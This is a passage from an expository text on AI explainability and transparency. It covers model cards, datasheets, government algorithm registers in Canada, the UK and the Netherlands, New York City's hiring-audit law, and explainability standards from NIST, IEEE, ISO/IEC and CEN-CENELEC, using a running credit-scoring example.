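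People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, and the answer depends on the alternative they have in mind. In the credit example, an applicant with a score of 30 may ask why the bank refused them instead of approving them. The answer is the missed payment. If they ask why they scored lower than a colleague who got 40, the answer is that the colleague has held the same job for longer.

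People's explanations are also selective. An event has many causes, and people mention one or two, often the unusual ones. A list of 20 attributions may be more complete, but the reader still has to work out which matter.

Finally, explanations are social. The person explaining considers what the listener already knows, and the listener can ask another question. A counterfactual in a refusal letter is contrastive and selective, but the applicant can't ask follow-up questions the way MYCIN's users could by repeatedly typing WHY.

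For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. They then had a language model explain a classifier's verdicts in similar terms, such as whether a review describes a real experience. In a test, 166 participants found these explanations more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy and persuasive than highlighted words. But the cues that make sense to readers may not be the ones the classifier used, and people who find an explanation persuasive may accept a wrong verdict more readily.

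Explanations can also leave out information that people need to act. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, who imagined using AI advice on drug doses or on which course a pupil should take. The participants mentioned 12 kinds of information and 60 actions they might take with it, such as calling a pharmacist, messaging a colleague or talking to a carer. One doctor wanted to see which variables the model had used but struggled to name any use for them beyond trusting the system more. The study did not include patients or pupils, who can't change a dose or course placement themselves and would have to persuade the doctor or teacher that the advice was wrong.

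## Model documentation and public registers of algorithms, 2018 to 2026

An explanation of one output doesn't show how often a system is wrong or whether it fails some groups more than others. From 2018, researchers proposed standard documents that disclose such facts about a whole system, and several governments introduced disclosure rules for the systems their own departments use. These documents don't explain why a particular applicant scored 30, but they are useful to auditors, journalists and other developers. This fits Edwards and Veale's view that regulators and campaign groups should examine whole systems.

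### Datasheets for datasets

A model can pick up errors and gaps from its training data, and the developers who train it often did not collect that data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with a document about its origins and proper use. The idea came from the electronics industry, where each component has a datasheet with its test results and recommended uses. The paper was written mainly for dataset creators and the developers who use their datasets.

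A datasheet has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). They cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection and processing methods, suitable and unsuitable uses, and maintainer. In the credit example, the bank would have to state whether the loan records include every past applicant or only those who got a loan, and whether the payment histories came from the borrowers or a third party.

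*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using the datasheet to record how the dataset's creators dealt with missing values. If the bank's staff had filled gaps in the job histories with the most common answer, some records would show a long-held job that the person had never reported. A developer who didn't know this might train a model on those entries as if they were facts.

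*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also lists policymakers, consumer advocates and people whose records are in the data as possible readers of datasheets. For example, a consumer group could use a datasheet to object that a bank's records leave out recent immigrants. A borrower could learn that the bank used records like theirs, but not whether their own record was correct.

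### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. The card has nine sections, which *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes in more detail. A short card for the bank's model might look like this, with invented figures.

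| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Points formula, version 2, from the bank's risk department, with a contact address |
| Intended use | Decisions on personal loans, not on mortgages or job applications |
| Factors | Age group, because young people have had less time to hold a job for long |
| Metrics | Share of loans for which the model's prediction was wrong |
| Evaluation data | 3,000 past loans that the bank did not use for training |
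| Training data | 12,000 other loans from the same years |
| Quantitative analyses | Wrong for 240 of 3,000 borrowers (8%): 65 of the 500 under 30 (13%) and 175 of the 2,500 others (7%) |
| Ethical considerations | The model does not use age, but length of employment is related to it |
| Caveats and recommendations | The bank does not know whether people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate the error rate among them |

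A regulator could use the model card to ask the bank why the model is wrong nearly twice as often for borrowers under 30. Another lender thinking of buying the model could compare it with a competing model. The card is much less useful to the refused applicant because it doesn't show their score or whether the missed payment on their record is genuine. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* reports a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

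Datasheets and model cards began as voluntary proposals, and good ones take time to write. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets, including COMPAS and the German credit records that Krishna and colleagues used. It uses a shorter format, called a data brief, for other datasets because resources were too limited to write many more full datasheets.

Model cards have spread further, especially on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. That gives developers some reason to write a card, but not necessarily to complete the sections that make the model look bad. The bank could fill in all nine sections but report only the 8% average under "quantitative analyses", leaving out the comparison by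 age. Developers of general-purpose models have since published longer documents of the same kind, and standards bodies have drawn up a taxonomy of what such documents can cover.

### Canada's four impact levels

In 2019, Canada's federal government used the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* to order its own departments to disclose information. The directive covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a department can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on each result. Article 22 of the GDPR is much easier to avoid this way because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

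Before a Canadian government department starts using a system, it must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into a percentage score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. The score depends on factors such as how long a decision's effects last, whether they are reversible and how risky the data are. Adopting the safeguards required for a level does not lower the system's level.

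| Level | Expected impact | Approval needed | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, often brief and reversible | None | None |
| II | Moderate, often short-term and likely reversible | None | Documentation |
| III | High, often ongoing and difficult to reverse | Head of the department's civil service | Documentation and courses |
| IV | Very high, often permanent | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Documentation, repeated courses and a check that staff completed them |

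The duty to explain also grows with the impact level. Under the version in force in April 2024, a department using a lower-impact system had to publish a general explanation of its common results. For higher-impact systems, it had to give people an individual explanation in plain language whenever it denied them a benefit or service or took regulatory action. Both explanations had to mention ways to challenge the decision, where appropriate. At the higher levels, a human also had to make the final decision.

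Under the directive, researchers and journalists can read the assessments, along with expert reviews of all but the lowest-impact systems. A person whose claim a department refuses gets an explanation of "how and why the decision was made" and can use it in an appeal. The directive requires departments to tell people about existing ways to appeal, but not to create or improve them.

The Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments that don't comply, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense, although it belongs to the same government. The directive also protects the government's ability to investigate by requiring departments that buy proprietary software to keep the right to test it and to let outside auditors test it. Houston's school district had no such right over the software that rated its teachers.

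The government tightened the directive's wording in November 2024. Departments must now approve and publish their assessments, whereas the earlier text required them to release the results, according to *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Federal guidance still used the four levels in July 2026. The directive applies to most federal institutions but not to provinces, private companies or certain independent bodies such as the Office of the Auditor General.

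### The UK's transparency records

In 2020, after cancelling exams because of the pandemic, the UK used an algorithm to estimate pupils' grades. The algorithm unfairly favoured pupils at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, cites the resulting controversy as a reason for governments to disclose more, and argues that sharing information earlier could have reduced harm in cases like this.

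In November 2021 the UK government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing "algorithmic tools", a term it chose because it covers many kinds of software. Public bodies tested the template in 2022. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation describes the first six reports, which covered central administrations, police forces and regulators.

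The template has a plain-language summary for the public (Tier 1) and more detail for experts (Tier 2), according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that the records describe the data, the underlying technology, how the organisation manages risks and what trained staff do with the results.

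*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021), the government's page for the template, lists civil society groups, journalists, academic researchers and other public bodies among the intended readers. They can compare tools and question the organisation responsible. A person whose benefit claim was refused can learn that the department uses a tool and what role its staff play. But the record describes the tool in general, so the claimant still needs to find out what it did in their case.

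Publishing became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. Departments had until the end of that year to publish a record of every relevant tool they had identified by March. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that they met this target, and by April 2026 there were 125 records. The target did not cover arm's-length bodies and counted only tools that departments had identified themselves, so meeting it doesn't establish that the list is complete.

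### The Dutch algorithm register

The Dutch government's national register is about eleven times as large as the British one. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 participating organisations. The difference in size doesn't measure how much more Dutch officials disclose, because many of the Dutch entries come from municipalities and neither country has a reliable count of the algorithms that its public bodies use.

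Some entries give more information than others. In one, the health inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it decide which new care providers to look at first. The entry classifies the algorithm as "impactful" and mentions a data protection impact assessment. In another, Amsterdam describes software that recognises objects such as rubbish in images, but the line for an impact assessment reads "Field not filled in." Amsterdam had placed that entry in the less sensitive category of "other algorithms", so the missing information may matter less than it would for a system that assesses people.

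Participation was also uneven. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. Dordrecht and Maastricht had joined but published none, and Amstelveen had not joined. A municipality with no descriptions may have no relevant algorithms, or its staff may not have described them yet, and residents cannot tell which.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called for government bodies to be required to register their algorithms in its report *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* ("Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve", 2025). Ministries had meanwhile set their own deadlines. The infrastructure ministry told its divisions to register all high-risk systems in 2025 and all other impactful algorithms by 2026. The finance ministry planned to finish registering the eligible algorithms of the tax and customs services in 2025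 and those of the office that pays childcare and other benefits in 2026. The finance ministry also has a category for algorithms exempt from publication.

Struycken, then state secretary for justice, called publication in the register an essential part of citizens' legal protection. Publication can help a lawyer or campaign group discover that a system exists and ask for more information. A resident who thinks a system misjudged them has to find the right entry and then use the ordinary procedures for objecting to a decision.

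A public register at least gives readers one place to look. Since February 2025, Australia has required federal agencies to publish statements about their use of AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies had not made their statements easy to find or informative.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City went further by requiring private employers to publish test results. Its council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. The law covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must do three things:

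- hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity
- post a summary of the latest results on its website
- notify candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The main result in an audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 would still allow the employer to use the tool, because it requires a measurement but sets no minimum. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the published figure could become evidence in a lawsuit.

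The law's supporters expected candidates to use this information to avoid biased tools, and employers to choose fairer tools in response. *Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether candidates could find it. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
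|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Eleven employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for other kinds of work. Some employers may also have sent the notice to applicants instead of posting it, which is legal, and the students would have missed it because they didn't apply for any jobs. That wouldn't explain the missing audits, which employers must post publicly.

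The audits that the students did find were hard to use. Employers had put them in page footers, lists of frequently asked questions and downloadable files, among privacy notices and diversity reports. None explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. A rejected woman can't tell from an impact ratio of 0.9 for women why the tool scored her as it did. She also can't compare that ratio with one for the employer's human recruiters, because the employer doesn't have to publish it. In its notice, the employer must explain how to ask for another selection process, but it doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

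### Why employers could decide whether the law applied

*Null Compliance* explains why about 95% of the employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

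Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and CV 30% each. The score has the largest weight, so the employer must publish an audit. The other gives the score 30%, and the interview and CV 35% each. This employer doesn't have to publish anything, even though the score could still determine who gets the job in a close case. Each employer works out its own weights, and candidates can't see them.

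An employer without a posted audit may therefore have no such tool, have one that it considers exempt, or be breaking the law. The researchers called this "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful. They contacted the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, which may be the clearest sign that the law changed anyone's behaviour.

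Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination case could cost far more. Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published results therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

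The audits are also incomplete. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and 20% of the impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't access the vendor's training data.

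*Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that reduces a candidate's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give that result. It also recommends a common format for the audits and a single public repository, which would at least let researchers follow impact ratios over time.

### The State Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. This is a weak method if candidates don't know that an employer used a tool on them. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

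DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's findings on the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had published an audit, so neither check could show how many employers had failed to publish a required one.

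The department replied that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no such power.

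The department has since gained money, staff and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes algorithmic decision-making as an early priority of the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

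## Standards for explainability and the groups that write them, 2017 to 2026

Local Law 144 did not require a common place or format for publishing bias audits, so New York's employers chose their own. A technical standard can settle such matters for a whole industry by defining a term, listing what a report must contain or specifying how to run a test. Since 2017, professional societies, government agencies and standards bodies have published documents on explainability. They have produced far more definitions and advice than tests that a system could fail.

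### Principles and guidance, 2017 to 2021

In January 2017 the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, published seven principles for organisations that make decisions with algorithms. It encouraged them to explain both the procedure an algorithm follows and the particular decisions it leads to, and called for ways for people harmed by a decision to question it and get redress. It also said that an organisation should be responsible for its algorithm's decisions even if it can't explain in detail how the algorithm reached them, so a bank could not excuse wrongly refusing a loan by saying that nobody can follow its neural network. But the principles are voluntary, and they are too short to specify what a bank should write in a letter to an applicant it refuses.

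The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, published more practical guidance in May 2020. It wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation, which the credit example can illustrate. In that example, the bank has refused an applicant who scored 30 when the pass mark was 50.

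| Type | What the bank might tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | A missed payment on your record kept your score below 50 |
| Responsibility | The risk department runs the model, and this employee can arrange a human review |
| Data | We used your employment history and a credit agency's record of your payments |
| Fairness | These are the checks we make for unfair treatment of particular groups |
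| Safety and performance | In our last test, the model was wrong for 8% of borrowers |
| Impact | This is how the refusal may affect you and any later application |

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations belong in the first row. An applicant who never missed a payment would probably find the second and third rows more useful, because they cover where the false entry came from and who can review the case. The ICO and the Turing Institute had also consulted two citizens' juries. The jurors wanted explanations more in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine, where they put accuracy first. The guidance is not a statutory code, so a bank that ignores it breaks the law only if it also breaks the underlying data protection rules.

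The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, published four principles in September 2021.

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at the output. This is close to faithfulness.
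- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system can satisfy some of these principles and fail others. If the bank's letter gave the applicant's age as the reason, anyone could understand the explanation, but it would be inaccurate because the formula doesn't use age. The formula also has a problem with knowledge limits. A person who has never borrowed money has no missed payment on record, so B = 1 and they receive 20 points, even though their clean record is no evidence of how they repay. Under NIST's fourth principle, the system should recognise such a case, perhaps by passing it to an employee. NIST did not set a measure or a pass mark for any of the four principles.

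### How a standard is made and what force it has

A standard usually starts as a proposal with a defined scope. A working group drafts the text, others comment on it, and the members vote. IEEE, an international association of engineers, lets individuals take part in many of its working groups and votes. ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts and vote on behalf of their countries. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

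Europe has its own standards organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Both are private bodies with members from 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21, which experts join through their national standards bodies.

The documents these groups publish differ in what happens to an organisation that doesn't follow them.

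- Guidance describes options or makes recommendations. Nobody can fail it.
- A certifiable standard contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 has such requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 has requirements for the auditors. Certification is voluntary, though customers may insist on it.
- A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested, reviewed and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following it is also voluntary, but it creates a presumption of complying with the law.

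According to the European Commission, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement, which moves the burden of proof to public authorities. If a regulator thinks the company's documentation is inadequate, the regulator has to show that it doesn't meet the requirement. A company that followed ordinary guidance would still have to prove its own compliance.

A certificate for one purpose may therefore not help with another. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as a harmonised standard for quality management and decided it could not. The Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman cited "foundational differences" between the concepts of risk in the standard and in the EU's AI Act. ISO management standards are largely about risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights.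 For example, a bank can manage risks to its own objectives well and still refuse loans to people who would have repaid them.

### Transparency in five grades

IEEE 7001-2021 defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including both robots and software. It has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. If a bank's loan officers use scoring software, for example, the scale for users applies to them.

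| Level | What users get | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with example situations | A manual that sets out the formula |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Practice applications to score |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | A button that shows why an applicant scored 30 |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in another situation | A form in which the loan officer removes the missed payment and sees the score rise to 50 |
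| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | Comments that change with the case and the loan officer's experience |

If the bank has the manual, the practice applications and the button, but no form for trying out changes, its software reaches level 3 for loan officers. Applicants never use the software, and if the bank publishes nothing about it, the same system gets 0 on the scale for the general public. A buyer who sees only the higher grade might think the bank explains its decisions to applicants.

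A tester could confirm the grade quickly by checking that the button exists, but checking whether its answers are correct would take longer. IEEE 7001 defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, so a button that gave plausible but invented reasons would not qualify. However, the levels grade the kinds of information people receive, not how faithful it is, and whoever specifies the system chooses which level it has to reach.

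### The unfinished IEEE standard for explainable systems

Another IEEE group set out to decide when a supplier may call a system explainable. It submitted its proposal in December 2020, and IEEE authorised the project, P2976, on 10 February 2021. The proposal, IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), mentions the DARPA programme and the many products whose makers claimed they were explainable. No standard gave buyers a way to classify those products. The group knew of NIST's draft principles but regarded them as less technical and more concerned with ethics.

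The planned standard would list mandatory and optional requirements for a system to be "recognized as explainable" and define partial and full explainability separately. It would also include an XML schema, a machine-readable template for recording which requirements a system meets. About 20 people expected to work on the standard. They planned to hold a first ballot in January 2024 and submit the finished text that July. Their authorisation ran out at the end of 2025.

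The group missed both dates. On 4 November 2025, eight weeks before the authorisation expired, IEEE approved the project again under a new title, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The description still includes mandatory requirements and the two grades, but no longer mentions the XML schema. In June 2026 IEEE still listed P2976 as an active project, and the group had not published a standard.

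Meanwhile, a different working group finished a guide, IEEE 2894-2024, which IEEE approved in February 2024. The guide describes the types of explanation method, when each one is suitable and how to evaluate their performance (IEEE, 2024). This group presumably had an easier task because it could describe several methods side by side, whereas the P2976 group has to decide which systems fail.

That decision is hard because explainability depends on the audience. The bank's formula would surely count as fully explainable to a loan officer who has it on paper. The refused applicant can't follow a formula that the bank keeps secret, so the label "fully explainable" would mislead them unless it came with a statement of who can understand the system. The 2021 proposal lists engineers, scientists and end users as the standard's stakeholders, but not people like the applicant.

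### The ISO/IEC list of what to disclose

ISO and IEC published two relevant documents in late 2025, one on transparency and one on explainability. *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) is a four-level classification of information that an organisation might disclose.

- Context: the system's effects on society and the environment, including workers and consumers.
- System: its intended and precluded uses, capabilities, limitations, logging and test results.
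- Model: the algorithm, its inputs, how developers built it and how often it is right.
- Dataset: where the data came from, how people prepared them and what biases they contain.

The last two levels overlap substantially with model cards and datasheets. The taxonomy is modular, which helps when several companies contribute to one system. If the bank buys a language model to read payslips and feeds the results into its points formula, it can refer to the supplier's documentation for the model, write its own for the formula and describe the permitted uses of the whole system. An auditor investigating a misread payslip would then know which company to ask.

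The document does not require the bank to fill in every item. It gives examples of information that may be inappropriate to disclose, such as source code that includes proprietary code, a dataset's funding if a contract forbids disclosing it, and the pay of the people who labelled the data. Organisations may also weigh the costs and benefits of each item to find the "appropriate level of transparency". Some of these exceptions protect people's privacy. But the bank itself weighs the costs and benefits, and it has an interest in keeping its formula secret. An applicant can't tell from a missing item whether the bank had a good reason to leave it out.

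CEN adopted the taxonomy without changes in November 2025, and its members had until May 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. Adoption made it a European standard but did not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because that presumption requires the standard to be cited in the Official Journal.

### The ISO/IEC guide to explanation methods

ISO/IEC's document on explainability is TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, published in September 2025. It defines explainability by whether a given audience can understand the system's behaviour. A note to the definition adds that a method need not produce an explanation, because it can also help people interpret the system for themselves.

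The specification sorts the technical approaches into four classes.

| Class | How it works | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Developers study how the system behaves on selected cases, including its errors | Scoring all four possible applicants |
| Post hoc methods | A separate method explains one output or the model as a whole | Shapley values or a counterfactual for the score of 30 |
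| Inherently interpretable components | Developers build the system from parts that people can follow | The points formula itself |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Developers design the system to produce informative steps or outputs | A model that writes a reason next to each score |

These classes give very different assurances. A person who has the formula can check the calculation, but a reason that a model writes next to its score may be as loosely connected to the calculation as the bird descriptions from the DARPA programme were. The specification also has developers consider the audience's expertise, how complete and deep the explanation should be, and whether to use numbers, pictures, text or examples.

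The specification opens with the importance of people understanding decisions that affect their lives. It then gives examples of how explanations can help developers, users, service providers and policymakers, but none for the people affected. The clause on these people, under the term "AI subject", fits on one page with the clauses on platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, policymakers and regulators, while explanation methods take up more than twenty pages. An applicant who wants to read the recommendations for people like them has to buy the specification, which ISO sells for 204 Swiss francs.

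The specification has a four-page annex on concerns and limitations, which ISO/IEC label "informative", meaning that it contains no requirements. The document as a whole describes methods and gives guidance, so a bank could choose whichever method, or whichever reference applicant for its Shapley values, gives the most convenient reasons and still cite the specification.

### The late European standards

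The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the details. The Commission first requested these standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and issued a revised request in 2025. The standards cover ten areas, including risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and quality management. The request does not include Article 86, which lets people affected by some decisions ask the deployer for an explanation.

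A harmonised standard normally goes through five steps.

1. The Commission sends a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover.
2. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and interested parties can comment.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission compares the standard with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

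A member state or the European Parliament can still object after the last step, and the Commission may then withdraw or restrict the citation.

JTC 21 fell far behind schedule. Its draft on logging reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the planned date of 12 February 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1*. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

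In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to publish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would complete the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the drafts would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

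Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an article by the law firm CMS. The drafts cover some of the most disputed subjects, including bias, datasets and the trustworthiness of high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry remained open to everyone and that the measures were temporary.

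Delay also causes problems, because without standards each provider has to work out for itself what the Act requires. Still, the treatment of comments is a weakness. A consumer group might point out during the enquiry that a draft would let providers leave out an important limitation. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, it becomes a standard with the gap still in it. Once the Commission cites that version, providers can rely on it until JTC 21 finishes the next one.

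### The first standard under the AI Act

JTC 21 has finished one major standard for the Act, EN 18286, on quality management systems. These are the procedures and records a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the law. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act. The enquiry on the draft ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Besides the national bodies, 17 partner organisations could comment, including trade unions, consumer representatives and equality bodies.

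CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes the standard as turning legal requirements into processes that auditors can verify. If a company supplies a credit model to banks, an auditor could check whether the company has a procedure for testing the model, whether staff follow it and whether they keep records. These checks may well reduce the number of bad models on the market. But a company with sound procedures can still supply a model that misjudges a particular applicant, and the audit would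 not tell that applicant why they scored 30.

### The draft standard on transparency

The standard closest to the subject of explanation is prEN 18229-2, where "pr" marks a draft. It belongs to a series on trustworthiness.

| Part | Subject | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, the automatic recording of what a system does | Enquiry began on 28 May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Still a draft on 3 November |
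| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft published on 7 August, with comments in Germany open until 7 October |

JTC 21 has rearranged the series more than once. In 2025 part 2 was about accuracy and robustness, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). In March 2026 ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project notice from Serbia's standards body, still listed transparency and human oversight together in part 3. By July they were separate, so human oversight could go out for comment on its own. It did so in August, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

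The transparency draft contains definitions, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It supports Article 13 of the Act, under which a provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German association of electrical engineers, lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's capabilities and limitations, human oversight arrangements, maintenance and how the system keeps logs.

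In the credit example, the company that built the model would give these instructions to the bank. They could help the applicant indirectly, since a loan officer who read that the model treats people with no borrowing history as having a clean record would know to look more closely at such cases. But Article 13 does not require the provider to send the applicant anything, so the bank would still have to write the refusal letter, even if the standard for Article 13 were very good.

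The terms also remain unsettled. VDE takes its definitions from an older ISO/IEC report on software testing, which defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". The 2025 taxonomy defines it as relevant people receiving appropriate information. The bank could meet the older definition by publishing its code, without giving applicants anything they can use.

### What a test could establish

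The Commission reviews standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. Two testers examining the same system should get the same result. These criteria suit some parts of explainability much better than others.

Testers can easily agree whether a system has a function that explains its outputs and whether its instructions list its limitations. They can also check some explanations by running the model. If the bank's letter states that the applicant would have got the loan with no missed payment on record, a tester can change B from 0 to 1 and see the score rise from 30 to 50. Anyone with access to the model would get the same result, so a standard could require this check for every counterfactual a system produces.

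Feature attributions are harder to test. A standard would first have to choose a reference case and a measure of faithfulness, and Dembinsky counted 41 groups of metrics. If the standard leaves the choice open, a provider can pick the metric on which its method does best, but if it requires a particular metric, developers may design explanations to score well on it without making them more faithful in other ways.

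Whether people understand an explanation depends on who they are, so explanations have to be tested on their intended readers. Testers could show a bank's refusal letter to 200 recent loan applicants and ask which fact led to the refusal. For the result to mean the same thing everywhere, a standard would have to specify the participants, the question and the share of correct answers needed to pass. NIST and ISO/IEC both define a good explanation partly by its audience, but neither sets a pass mark. Providers therefore decide whom their explanations are for and whether they are clear enough.

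### The complaint about how Europe writes its standards

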